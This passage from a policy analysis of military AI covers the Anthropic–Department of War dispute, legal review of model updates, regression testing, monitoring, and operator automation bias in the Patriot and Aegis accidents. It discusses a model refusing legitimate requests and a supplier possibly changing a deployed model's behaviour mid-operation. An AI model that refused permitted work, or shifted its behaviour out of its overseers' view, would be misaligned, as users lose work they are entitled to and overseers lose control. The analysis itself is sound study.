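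Anthropic accepted that the department makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier. The California court said the department was free to choose its vendors. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from a think tank that supports the department's position, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. The remaining dispute is over whether a company may sell to the military on conditions, and what the government may do to a company that insists on them.

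Better test results would not settle these questions, because they are about authority. Even if Claude never made a mistake, someone would still have to decide whether a company could forbid its use in an autonomous weapon.

### Do supplier limits make a tool unpredictable?

The department also argued that Anthropic's restrictions made Claude unreliable for the people using it. How far that is true depends on the kind of restriction.

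A contract term can leave officers unsure what they are allowed to do, even though it does not change the software's output. An officer might not know, for example, whether a soldier who approves 40 targets in ten seconds is engaged in autonomous warfare. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the department at a December 2025 meeting to call them in real time if it needed an exception. Such calls would be unworkable in a fast-moving battle. Michael also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Anthropic called this a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection. But the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) cites the episode as a reason for the department's doubts.

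Built-in refusals are a more direct threat to reliability. Suppose a model refuses one legitimate request in 500. Testers who try 300 such requests have a better than even chance of seeing no refusals, but a headquarters that sends 2,000 a day will get about four. If one of them concerns incoming missiles, the delay could kill people. Still, an officer can see a refusal and turn to another method, whereas a confident wrong answer may go unnoticed.

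Michael went further in his memo recommending the designation, warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. The evidence did not support this. Anthropic showed that it could not access, alter or shut down a deployed model, and the California court found that the government had backed away from the claim. The appeals court's argument about future versions was stronger, because Anthropic trains each new model and could add restrictions to it, and the department cannot keep using an old model forever. Testing a new version before accepting it would reduce this risk, though no test can find every request the model would refuse.

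At the May hearing, reported in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), Judge Katsas summed up the remaining concern: "The model is unpredictable." But the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. Replacing Claude with another company's model would therefore remove Anthropic's restrictions but still leave the department with an opaque model. The judge's remark also gives some support to Anthropic's view that such a model should not choose whom to kill.

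### Why a lawful use can still be unreliable

Anthropic's exception for autonomous weapons rested partly on reliability. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet dependable enough for the task, given how grave a mistake could be. The exception for surveillance reflected a similar concern that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. It also reflected an objection that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. Anthropic also told the court that dropping its limits would contradict its "deeply held values".

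A weapons review catches some unreliable tools, such as weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. But the rules that protect civilians don't cover every serious failure. Suppose the drone that hunts self-propelled guns attacks its own army's guns once in every 20 encounters. That fault alone would not make it an unlawful weapon, but no sensible commander would want to use it.

As with the tank finder, false alarms in surveillance can outnumber correct results when the targets are rare. Suppose the law allows an agency to search the records of 10 million people for 1,000 spies, using a model that classifies 99% of people correctly. About 99 in every 100 people it flags as spies will be innocent. A court ruling that the search is lawful would not make the model more accurate.

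The department can reply that "any lawful use" only gives it permission, so it need not use Claude for a task that Claude does badly. It also tests each new model before approving it for operations. This is a good answer to the charge that the standard commits the military to reckless uses. But the department must then rely on its own checks to catch whatever the supplier would have ruled out, at a time when its independent test office has lost most of its staff.

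A supplier's veto is a crude substitute for those checks. Anthropic knows how Claude behaves in its own tests, but Claude's performance in a weapon would also depend on the sensors, the target and the surroundings. A reviewing lawyer can approve a weapon with conditions, but Anthropic's exception ruled out lethal autonomous warfare altogether. A contract limit may also stay in force after later models no longer have the weakness that justified it.

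The supplier's knowledge is useful even if the supplier has no veto. The government could require a company to hand over its test results and list known failures, and officials could then decide which uses to allow. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on 2 June, would move in this direction. Before deploying high-consequence AI, including software that recommends targets, the department would have to complete realistic testing and a separate legal review, and document the system's known limitations and failure modes. A senior official would have to confirm all this in writing.

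### What other suppliers have agreed

In May 2026 the Department of Defense announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their products on its classified networks. The White House fact sheet does not give the terms. Hegseth instructed in January that such contracts include "any lawful use" language, but a company may also have negotiated technical safeguards or a right to withdraw.

OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed in a leaked internal memo as "safety theater". The memo is weak evidence about what OpenAI's safeguards can do, because Amodei was criticising a competitor and the court order that quotes the memo does not explain how the layer works. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

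Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised the same concerns. Those suppliers may have tested for different things or preferred not to risk a contract, so their silence does not show that their models are reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Henderson warned in her dissent that whichever company replaces Anthropic will face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and risking designation. A supplier in that position has less reason to insist on a limit, even when its own tests support one.

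## Updates after approval

Testers, lawyers and senior officials approve one version of a tool, but its developers usually keep changing it. Goussac and Liivoja compare acquiring some military AI to buying a service rather than a product, because the software needs updates to stay safe and effective. Armies may want those updates urgently. If an enemy starts hiding its guns under netting, a drone whose model learned from pictures of uncovered guns may miss them until engineers retrain the model.

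The approval may not cover the retrained model, because nobody has yet shown that it behaves like the old one. Wood and Hamilton warn that even small changes to the data or the training process can shift a model's behaviour significantly, often in ways that are hard to understand. A developer who has added only 2,000 photographs can't assume the effect is small.

### What can change, and who would notice

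Retraining changes a tool's model, but a tool can also change without retraining. Some tools look things up in stored data, such as photographs of enemy vehicles, and give different answers when someone replaces the data. A language model follows a prompt, the standing written instructions for its job, and rewording the prompt can affect every answer. A supplier may also replace the general-purpose model that a headquarters program uses with a newer one. Finally, a unit may give unchanged software a new task.

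| Change | Would a user notice? | Would the reviewing lawyer notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Perhaps a new version number, but not which errors have changed | Only if the developer reports it |
| New data in the tool's store | The person who loads it would | Probably not, because the version number stays the same |
| New prompt or setting | The person who makes the change would | Probably not |
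| Replaced underlying model | Often, because the answers read differently or arrive faster | Only if someone has a duty to report it |
| New task | Yes, but it may not seem like a change to the tool | Only if the unit mentions it |

Changing a single setting can matter as much as installing a new model. Suppose the drone that hunts self-propelled guns gives each vehicle a score between 0 and 1 and attacks if the score reaches 0.9. At that threshold it finds 80 of 100 guns and, as in the original tests, mistakes none of 600 civilian vehicles for guns. A technician then lowers the threshold to 0.7. The drone now finds 95 of the 100 guns but also attacks 18 of the 600 civilian vehicles. The crew would notice that it was destroying more guns and would probably consider the change an improvement.

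The easiest change for lawyers to miss is the use of an existing system for a new task, because engineers haven't modified the system. The UK Ministry of Defence accepts that novel uses of existing equipment may need a legal review, but its lawyers can review only the uses they hear about.

### The review backlog

Suppose a weapons review takes 90 days and the developer issues a new release every 14 days. If lawyers start reviewing the first release on the day it is issued, six newer releases will exist by the time they approve it.

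The lawyers could instead start a review of every release on the day it appears. The average number of reviews in progress would then be the length of a review divided by the time between releases:

90 / 14 ≈ 6.4

Reviewers would therefore have six or seven reviews of one drone under way at once. In 2016 the British review team had a lawyer from each of the three armed services, and two lawyers had to sign each review. With this workload, each of the three would be handling four or five reviews at a time.

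Even with enough lawyers to review every release, the crew would always be flying a version between 90 and 104 days old. If the lawyers did one review at a time, each on the newest release, they would review about one release in six, and the version in use could be six months old. To keep up, they would have to finish each review within 14 days. Wood and Hamilton point out that testing alone can take longer than a developer needs to produce the next version. They add that a defect found at the end forces costly rework of everything built on top of it. In this example, a fault that the lawyers discovered on day 90 might also be in all six newer releases.

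Some systems change much faster. The Strategist's *Australian Defence AI policy risks writing modern EW out of the force* (2026) describes electronic warfare systems that detect and jam the radio links controlling enemy drones. These systems learn from each signal they detect, so their models change by the hour. A model that changed once an hour would change 2,160 times during a 90-day review. The article argues that officials should be accountable for how well they test and supervise such a system, not for predicting its every response.

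The author's company works on this technology and would benefit from looser rules, but the arithmetic is still correct. The argument covers only unarmed systems, and the article accepts strict rules for AI that helps forces select and destroy targets. Jamming is reversible, unlike a drone's attack on a tractor, although the author concedes that jamming can disrupt civilian communications.

### When an update reopens the review

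Lawyers cannot fully review every release, so they need a rule for choosing which ones to review. An update that requires review under one available rule may not require it under another.

Suppose engineers retrain the drone's recognition model on photographs of guns under netting but do not change the type of target, the score needed for an attack or the ban on flying in rain and snow. Testers then compare the old and new versions on dry, open ground.

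| Test | Approved version | Retrained version |
|---|---|---|
| Guns under netting found | 60 of 100 | 85 of 100 |
| Civilian vehicles mistaken for guns | 0 of 600 | 9 of 600 |

All nine mistakes are tractors under tarpaulins. At 40 civilian vehicles per flight, as before, that means about three wrongful attacks every five flights.

Buchan argues that an existing weapon becomes "new" under Article 36 only after a material change, which lawyers must judge case by case. In one of his examples, software that passively defends a state's own networks needs another review if engineers modify it to pursue attackers on the enemy's networks. A drone made smaller and lighter to save fuel does not need one, because its functionality has not materially changed.

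The retrained drone is still meant to attack the same guns, so a lawyer who followed these examples closely might decide that it needs no new review. Another lawyer could reply that a drone that attacks tractors has changed materially, even if its official function is the same. The same question arises in Belgium, which, according to a post on the ICRC's blog, reviews weapons already in its arsenal if a modification alters their function.

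The UK Ministry of Defence has a stricter rule, at least on paper. It requires further review after "any change" in a system's use or capability. The drone now finds more guns than before, which is a change in capability, so it would need a review even if it had never mistaken a tractor for a gun.

Australia has chosen to keep autonomous weapons under legal review throughout their life cycle. Damian Copeland, a colonel who directs operations and international law in the Australian Defence Force, describes three stages in the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024). Lawyers first tell designers what the law requires, then decide before use whether the weapon is lawful, and finally monitor whether it remains lawful in service. He also proposes testing each targeting function in realistic scenarios with different terrain, weather and tactical situations. The Australian Defence Force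 planned to try this method over one to two years.

Under this approach, a lawyer would learn of the retrained drone without anyone first having to call it new, though it would not necessarily get a full review. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) tells staff to seek legal advice on whether a weapon system needs a review and at what stages of its life. The department's older instruction on reviews covers "materially modified" weapons as well as new ones, so Australian lawyers still have to decide which modifications are material.

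Lawyers who review cyber weapons have dealt with frequent changes for longer. Developers often build a cyber tool for one operation or target and may have to modify it during the fighting. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), Vestner and Borgesano propose borrowing a standard from the Tallinn Manual, legal experts' study of how international law applies to cyber operations. It requires a new review after significant changes, but not after minor ones that leave operational effects the same. Attacks on tractors are clearly an operational effect, so the retrained drone would need a new review.

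That review might be quick. Vestner and Borgesano suggest that military lawyers who advise commanders could do it, and point to Germany, which reviews cyber tools while planning operations. This suits a tool that one team uses against one target, but an updated recognition model may go to 50 units at once, and 50 legal advisers could reach different conclusions. Buchan's doubt that lawyers in the field have the technical knowledge to review complex AI also applies.

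| Rule | Before testers try the retrained model | After the test results |
|---|---|---|
| Buchan's material change | Probably no review, because the function is the same | Arguable |
| Britain's change in use or capability | Probably a review, because engineers meant to improve its capability | Review |
| Australia's lifecycle review | Staff ask a lawyer whether it needs a review | Lawyers monitor it, and review it fully if the change is material |
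| Effects test from cyber weapons | Nobody can tell | Review |

Buchan's test is closer to Vestner and Borgesano's than it looks, since he cites the same page of the Tallinn Manual to support it. Their standard depends on the effects of using a system, whereas his examples are about what the system does. Effects are the better guide for AI, because retraining can change a model's errors without changing its function. But nobody knows the effects of a new version until someone has tested it, so an army that adopts Vestner and Borgesano's standard must test every release, even if its lawyers review only a few.

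Buchan rejects continuous review, and the backlog example supports him if "review" means the full 90-day procedure. But a material-change test can fail when changes are small and frequent. Suppose each release adds 0.1 percentage points to the drone's error rate. No single change looks material, yet after a year of 26 releases the rate has risen by 2.6 points. Lawyers can avoid this by comparing each release with the version they last approved, rather than the one just before it.

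A review can also go out of date even if the software hasn't changed. Buchan argues that a state must review a weapon again when the state's obligations under international law change. For example, a state that joined a treaty restricting autonomous weapons would have to review again those it already had.

### Approving a range of changes in advance

A lawyer could reduce the backlog by approving some future changes along with the first version. For the drone, the approval might read: "The developer may retrain the model on new photographs of the same guns, provided that the target, the attack score and the permitted weather stay the same and the new version passes the agreed test." The lawyer would still have to review a new target or a different underlying model. This is compatible with Buchan's approach because a change the lawyer has already considered is hard to call new.

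The drawback of approving changes in advance is that engineers and lawyers have to predict which ones they will need. If they set the limits too tightly, most releases will need a full review, and if they set them too loosely, the lawyer will have approved software that nobody has seen. The model that mistakes tractors for guns keeps the same target, score and weather limits, so only the test would stop it.

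The army should also record why a release did not need a review. British lawyers already write "non-reviews" when they decide that equipment falls outside Article 36, and they check whether it affects any related system that does need a review. A similar short note for each release would take far less time than a review, and investigators could consult it after an accident.

### Automatic regression tests

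A regression test repeats earlier trials on a new version to check whether anything has stopped working. The drone's developer could run each release on pictures of the same 600 civilian vehicles and have a computer mark the answers. That might take minutes, whereas test flights take weeks.

The pass mark is hard to choose. Suppose the army rejects any release that makes a single mistake on the 600 test vehicles. By the earlier formula for error-free trials, a release with a true error rate of 0.5% would pass only about 5% of the time, but one with a rate of 0.2% would pass about 30% of the time. The army would also reject many good releases, because a model that errs only once in 1,000 vehicles has a 45% chance of making at least one mistake in 600. Allowing one or two mistakes would keep more of the good releases but also let more of the bad ones through.

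The test also becomes less informative with repetition. A developer who sees the same 600 pictures 26 times a year will learn, perhaps without meaning to, how to build a model that does well on them. Testers can keep the pictures secret or replace some each time, but someone has to collect the new ones and identify every vehicle in them. A regression test can't reveal a failure in conditions that the pictures don't include.

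### Monitoring after fielding

Monitoring uses evidence from real operations. Someone records what the tool does, establishes the right answer for a sample of cases and counts the errors. If the count exceeds a threshold, the unit withdraws the tool or returns to an earlier version. Setting the threshold in advance matters because a commander in the middle of a battle has strong reasons to explain away a high error count.

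For example, the tank finder advises an analyst and wrongly flags 2% of civilian vehicles as tanks. Each week, analysts check a random sample of 100 civilian vehicles it has classified and expect to find about two mistakes. An update then raises the error rate to 8%.

| Withdraw the tool if analysts find | Chance of withdrawing it in a week when the rate is still 2% | Chance of withdrawing it in the first week at 8% |
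|---|---|---|
| 4 or more mistakes | 14% | 96% |
| 6 or more mistakes | 1.5% | 82% |

With the lower threshold, the unit would lose a sound tool about one week in seven. The higher threshold would seldom cause that, but it would leave nearly a one-in-five chance of keeping the faulty update beyond the first week. Checking more vehicles would reduce both risks but take more of the analysts' time.

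The same method works much less well for an autonomous weapon, because each mistake analysts count may mean that the drone has already destroyed a tractor. The developer can first run a new version on recordings from earlier flights, where it controls nothing. The crew also needs something to fall back on if the new version is withdrawn. The last approved version, the obvious choice, misses 40% of the guns under netting in this case.

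Monitoring also requires someone to be responsible for it, and GAO found that officials for three of ten US projects did not know whether anyone would do it continuously. Under Australia's 2026 policy, each AI capability has an "Accountable Officer" at each stage of its life. The policy also calls for ongoing assurance and evaluation after use. Before handing over responsibility, the officer must document the tool's risks, limitations and controls and explain them to the next officer. These documents give the new officer a baseline for judging updates, if each officer keeps them current.

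### Advisers inside defence firms

In their September 2026 article, Wood and Hamilton propose that the United States and other NATO countries place legal and operational advisers inside defence firms, so that review runs alongside development instead of beginning after a release is finished. The advisers would give input when a company wanted it. Wood and Hamilton expect this to help with weapons reviews, senior reviews and testing, though they see the greatest time pressure in the senior review.

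An adviser at the drone's developer might ask, before the retraining, whether the new photographs included tractors under tarpaulins. Adding some would be easy at that point. The final review would also take less time if the adviser made sure that the test records included the information the reviewing lawyer usually asks for. If review time fell from 90 days to 30, reviews would still overlap, but the lawyers would have two or three running at once instead of six or seven.

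Australian Defence Magazine describes a similar initiative in Australia called Lawful by Design, which helps companies treat legal requirements as part of the design. It also proposes that defence buyers ask bidders for evidence of legal compliance. A barrister makes the same case in Pump Court Chambers' *The lawyer belongs at the design table not the final gate*, recalling weapons that reached military units with problems that would have been cheap to fix earlier. The barrister now works on this problem, so is not a neutral judge of its importance.

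Wood and Hamilton say that the advisers would speed up reviews without adding oversight or overhead. The claim about overhead is doubtful, because the advisers would have to be paid, and military lawyers who understand machine learning are probably scarce.

A more serious objection is that the advisers would lose their independence. Someone who spends two years with a design team comes to share its deadlines and hopes for the product, and may want a job there later. An adviser who recommended the photographs for the retraining would also find it awkward to conclude that they were wrong for it.

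Under the proposal, the advisers only advise, and the state keeps the legal duty to review weapons. The objection would be decisive if the advisers approved the weapons themselves. British practice also suggests that lawyers can work closely with a project without belonging to it. The reviewing lawyers are in constant contact with procurement teams and send them draft reviews to check the technical facts. But the lawyers are outside the chains of command of the army, navy and air force, normally serve for three years, and need a second lawyer's signature on their reviews.

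Armies could adopt similar safeguards for advisers in firms. The government could pay the advisers, rotate them regularly, and forbid them to sign a review of anything they had worked on. The company would still decide when to consult them. It could ask for help with the parts of a design it was proud of and keep the adviser away from the rest. The reviewing lawyer might then trust the file more because an adviser had been involved, even though that adviser had never seen the tractor results. To guard against this, the army would need its own testers to choose some of the trials and report the results directly to the reviewing lawyer.

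## How operators' use departs from the design

Testers, lawyers and officials can decide which version of a tool a unit receives, but they have less control over how the unit uses it. Operators may switch on a mode meant for a different situation, work around a fault that keeps interrupting them, or stop checking outputs that are nearly always right. They can do this without changing the software or meaning to break a rule. The best evidence comes from older automated systems, because official inquiries have reconstructed what their operators saw and did, sometimes second by second. Those systems did not use machine learning, but their operators also had to supervise a machine that worked faster than they could.

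### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptor missiles at them. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, reports that an engineer at the main contractor told him the company had adapted the automatic mode's firing logic from Safeguard. The United States deployed Safeguard briefly in the 1970s to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Its operators would have had few friendly aircraft to worry about at that altitude, and in a nuclear war they would have accepted a high risk of error. Patriot covers lower and much busier airspace. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units in its guidance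 not to use the automatic mode.

In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to handle each step of an interception, so crews switched to automatic mode. Anecdotal reports described near misses with friendly aircraft, but no crew shot one down, and the Army came to trust the mode. Hawley warned against this in a 1992 paper, but the Army went on to cut operators' training and staff its crews with less experienced people.

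During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot's task was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Defense Secretary. But crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmissions.

On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado returning from Iraq began its descent towards an airbase in Kuwait. A Patriot crew's screen showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an electronic challenge, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and received no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing the pilot and navigator.

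The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found eight contributory factors. They include the following:

- Engineers had programmed Patriot to recognise anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so its criteria were very broad, and a descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have matched the known threat from Iraq.
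- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.
- The Tornado's own identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure, that the cockpit instruments did not show.
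- The Army had taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats, but not identifying false alarms.

If the crew had waited, the inquiry concluded, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

The American investigation put more weight on the Tornado's faulty equipment. It found that the crew had fired "in accordance with existing procedures and rules of engagement", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The finding means that a crew could follow every procedure and still shoot down a friendly aircraft.

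After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted an extra check before any launch. According to Hawley, units left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so none could fire until someone returned it to "ready". About ten days later, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing several batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the interceptor killed the pilot.

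Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that the military investigation attributed this second shootdown to operators at two Patriot batteries. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer who gave the order, because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. He had warned of such accidents for years and had an interest in being right, but the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also found that the Army had taught operators to trust the system.

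The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none did any damage. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,500 for every enemy missile. Patriot's largely automatic way of operating would suit a heavy missile attack, but the board called it a poor match for these conditions.

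With about 60 batteries in the region, friendly aircraft could have had up to 41,000 × 60, or roughly 2.5 million, encounters with a battery. If each encounter carried a one-in-a-million chance of a wrongful shot, the coalition could expect two or three such shots. By the earlier formula, testers would need about three million error-free trials to show with 95% confidence that the rate was that low. No test programme could have provided this assurance, so the coalition depended on operators to notice the rare mistakes.

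### Displays and controls on two warships

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system had collected accurate data, according to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The airliner was climbing, but a sailor reported that it was descending towards the ship.

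The large screens that the captain and his senior officers shared did not show live altitudes, so each operator had to read them on a smaller display at his own console. The officer who advised the captain on air threats had this display in front of him but did not look at it before passing on the report that the aircraft was descending. He later said he had no reason to doubt people he knew to be reliable. The captain had less than a minute to decide once the aircraft came within about ten miles.

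Another sailor had linked the aircraft to a signal used by Iranian F-14 fighters. His equipment received replies from one area at a time, and he had to move that area by hand to follow a target. He may have left the area over the airport, which the Iranian military also used, and picked up a different aircraft's signal.

The two senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, because the aircraft was heading for the ship and had not answered repeated warnings. Crowe still recommended studying a way to show on the shared screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

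On the Vincennes, the ship's computer system had the aircraft's correct altitude, but an officer believed a colleague instead. In this respect, the incident is a poor example of automation bias, though it is sometimes cited as one.

The captain of the destroyer John S. McCain trusted the automation too little. The ship's new touch-screen steering system raised 63 alerts in August 2017, most of them about steering and most quickly fixed. An investigation by Miller, Rose and colleagues for the news organisation ProPublica found that the captain had lost faith in the system and often ran it in backup mode. Normal mode required sailors at both stations to confirm a transfer of steering control, but backup mode let one station take control by itself so that the crew could still steer if an attack destroyed the bridge.

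On 21 August, in crowded waters near Singapore, the captain told a second sailor to take over control of the ship's speed. During the handover, someone unknowingly transferred the steering too, and the helmsman thought it had failed. Both sailors' screens showed which station had control, but only in a small box of green text. The handover had also separated the controls for the two propellers, so when the second sailor reduced speed, only one of them slowed. The ship swung into the path of a tanker, and ten sailors died.

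The steering had worked throughout, according to *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019), a summary from the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The agency blamed poor Navy oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It also concluded that the touch-screen design "increased the likelihood of the operator errors that led to the collision". The chief petty officer who was supposed to train the crew on the system had received less than an hour of instruction himself.

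### Whether procurement is to blame

In *Machine Failing*, a study in the Texas National Security Review, Ding (2024) argues that the causes of such accidents lie years earlier, in how the armed forces buy software. The armed forces have usually followed a "waterfall" process, in which contractors agree requirements, design the system, build it and then test it. Operators try it only near the end, when redesigning it is slow and expensive.

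Ding presents evidence that people had noticed some of the hazards in time to act on them. In the 1970s an Aegis engineer who had served on ships with earlier versions of such systems argued for a display of how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, but his employer did not add one. The Navy discussed the software requirements with the contractor in a single meeting of a few hours. Operational tests of Patriot showed that it could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected this or included it in operators' training. The designers who modernised the McCain's bridge did not consult the Navy's own experts on how people use equipment.

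An earlier Patriot failure supports Ding's argument more directly. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The software tracked missiles less precisely the longer it ran without a restart. Technical specialists knew this and had written a correction, but they did not treat it as urgent because they did not expect crews to leave the computer running for so long.

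For contrast, Ding examines the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. The US Air Force scheduled flights with a tool from Kessel Run, its own software unit, which develops programs in short cycles with constant feedback from users. The tool could not handle the evacuation's 2,627 flights and began to fail. The developers repaired it within 12 hours while liaison officers relayed what users needed.

Ding's four cases are good evidence that operators who joined these projects early could have exposed particular hazards while engineers could still remove them. They cannot show that waterfall development makes accidents more likely in general. Ding chose three accidents and one success, and a fair comparison would include waterfall systems that crews have used safely for decades. The accidents also had other causes, including exhausted sailors on the McCain and inexperienced Patriot crews. Ding acknowledges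 that the one success, Kessel Run, covers only one mission, in which a software failure would have been less dangerous than a mistaken missile launch.

Short development cycles also carry risks. A team that can change software in 12 hours can do so long before a lawyer finishes a 90-day review. In War on the Rocks (2025), two former directors of DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office, described the risks of fielding software-defined systems without rigorous testing. Early contact with users can help engineers decide what to build and testers decide what to try, but it does not replace testing.

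### Common routes to accidental misuse

Several patterns recur in these accidents, and all of them could affect an AI tool.

| Route | Example | Sign that it is happening |
|---|---|---|
| A unit gets a tool or method made for another task | Safeguard's firing logic in Patriot | The test report describes different targets or surroundings |
| A workaround becomes routine | Backup steering on the McCain | Crews use an emergency mode every day |
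| Users never learn of a limit | Patriot's loss of precision over time | A restriction appears in technical files but not in training |
| People drop a check when time is short | The unverified altitude on the Vincennes | Operators approve outputs faster than they can read the evidence |

Borrowing a method that works is often sensible, because adapting it takes less work than inventing a new one. But people may then trust the method in a new setting because it worked in the old one. Safeguard's logic was a reasonable choice for Safeguard, but the Army could infer little from that about how well the logic would work among friendly aircraft.

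Workarounds are harder for officials to notice because they make a fault tolerable. On the Navy's new bridges, one component malfunctioned if it tracked more than 150 ships, so the Navy told sailors to delete some before the total got that high. A Navy official told Miller and colleagues that the Navy's database of problems with major ship systems contained no report mentioning the steering system until the year after the collision. Before then, anyone who judged the system's reliability from that database would have found no sign of a problem.

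A workaround can also remove a protection that its users don't know about. The captain of the McCain chose backup mode to gain more direct control, but the manual on board was three years out of date, and the Navy itself did not fully understand the risk. Navy investigators found that nobody had clearly told crews about the system's known vulnerabilities. The same could happen with the conditions a lawyer attaches to the drone that hunts self-propelled guns, because a crew cannot follow a condition such as "never in rain" if it appears only in the legal file.

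Time pressure makes the other problems worse. The Patriot crew had one minute and a poor radio link, whereas a crew with an hour could telephone another unit, look up a restriction or compare two displays.

Once crews run a system in backup mode every week, a weapons review has to consider that mode as part of the system's normal or expected use, whatever the manual recommends.

### How many errors get past the operator

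A person who checks a tool's output can make up for some of its mistakes. The share of outputs that are wrong and still get through is

e × (1 − c)

where e is the share of outputs that are wrong and c is the share of those errors that the operator catches. Suppose a decision-support system makes 1,000 recommendations and 10% are wrong. An operator who catches 90% of the errors lets 10 through, or 1% of all recommendations. An operator who catches only 30% lets 70 through, or 7%.

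The system is equally reliable in both cases, so a test of the software alone would not reveal the difference. A better tool can even produce worse results if people check it less carefully. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations and engineers reduce its error rate from 10% to 2%, but operators are so impressed that the share of errors they catch falls from 90% to 30%. They would then miss 14 of the 20 wrong recommendations, compared with 10 of 100 before the improvement.

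This fall in the catch rate is plausible because rarer errors are harder to watch for. Hawley quotes the general who asked for help after the Patriot shootdowns: "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Long periods without a failure make operators complacent and leave them out of practice at the work they are supposed to take over.

The share of errors that analysts catch also depends on how quickly they have to work. If a proper check takes two minutes, 1,000 recommendations take about 33 hours to check, which is a day's work for four or five analysts. If the tool starts producing 5,000 a day and no analysts are added, they have 24 seconds for each. Critics of Lavender, the Israeli targeting system, raise this problem.

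Adding a second checker still leaves many errors uncaught, especially if the second relies on the first. Two operators who each catch 30% of errors independently let through 49 of the original 100 errors. If the second assumes that the first has done the work, close to 70 get through. On the Vincennes, the captain relied on his air-defence adviser, who relied on a sailor, so the report passed through several people without anyone checking it.

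The formula also leaves out the correct recommendations that operators reject. An operator who rejected every recommendation would catch every error but make the tool useless. A good operator has to tell the tool's right answers from its wrong ones, which takes more than general suspicion.

### Experiments on reliance

Approval could lead operators to catch a smaller share of errors if they think that testers and lawyers have already found them. Some relevant evidence comes from an experiment in the early 2020s with 9,016 adults in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's.

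They first completed five practice rounds, with feedback on each answer. In ten further rounds they saw partly or wholly obscured aircraft for seven or ten seconds and gave an answer. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers varied three things at random:

- whether the recommendation came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst
- whether it was correct
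- whether they described the adviser as having undergone "extensive testing and training" or as still undergoing it

Participants who received advice changed their answer 23% of the time. They changed it more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and trained. With that description, they followed human analysts more often than AI, but with the weaker description they followed AI more often than human analysts.

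A single sentence about testing made people more willing to defer. This is the best evidence here that approval on paper could reduce checking, but it is indirect because the description concerned testing and training, not a legal review or an official's signature. The averages also combine correct and incorrect advice, so by themselves they do not show how often people caught incorrect advice. Relying more on a tested adviser is reasonable if the tests were good, but it becomes a problem when people apply the results to conditions the testers never tried.

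The participants were also members of the public with little skill at the task. On average they got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. Trained aircraft spotters might behave differently, since participants who did better in practice were less likely to change their answers.

People with almost no background in AI were slightly inclined to reject the algorithm's advice. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. The researchers did not assign people to different amounts of AI education, so these differences may have had other causes. Still, the pattern suggests that short introductory courses could move operators from being too cautious about the algorithm's advice to relying on it too much.

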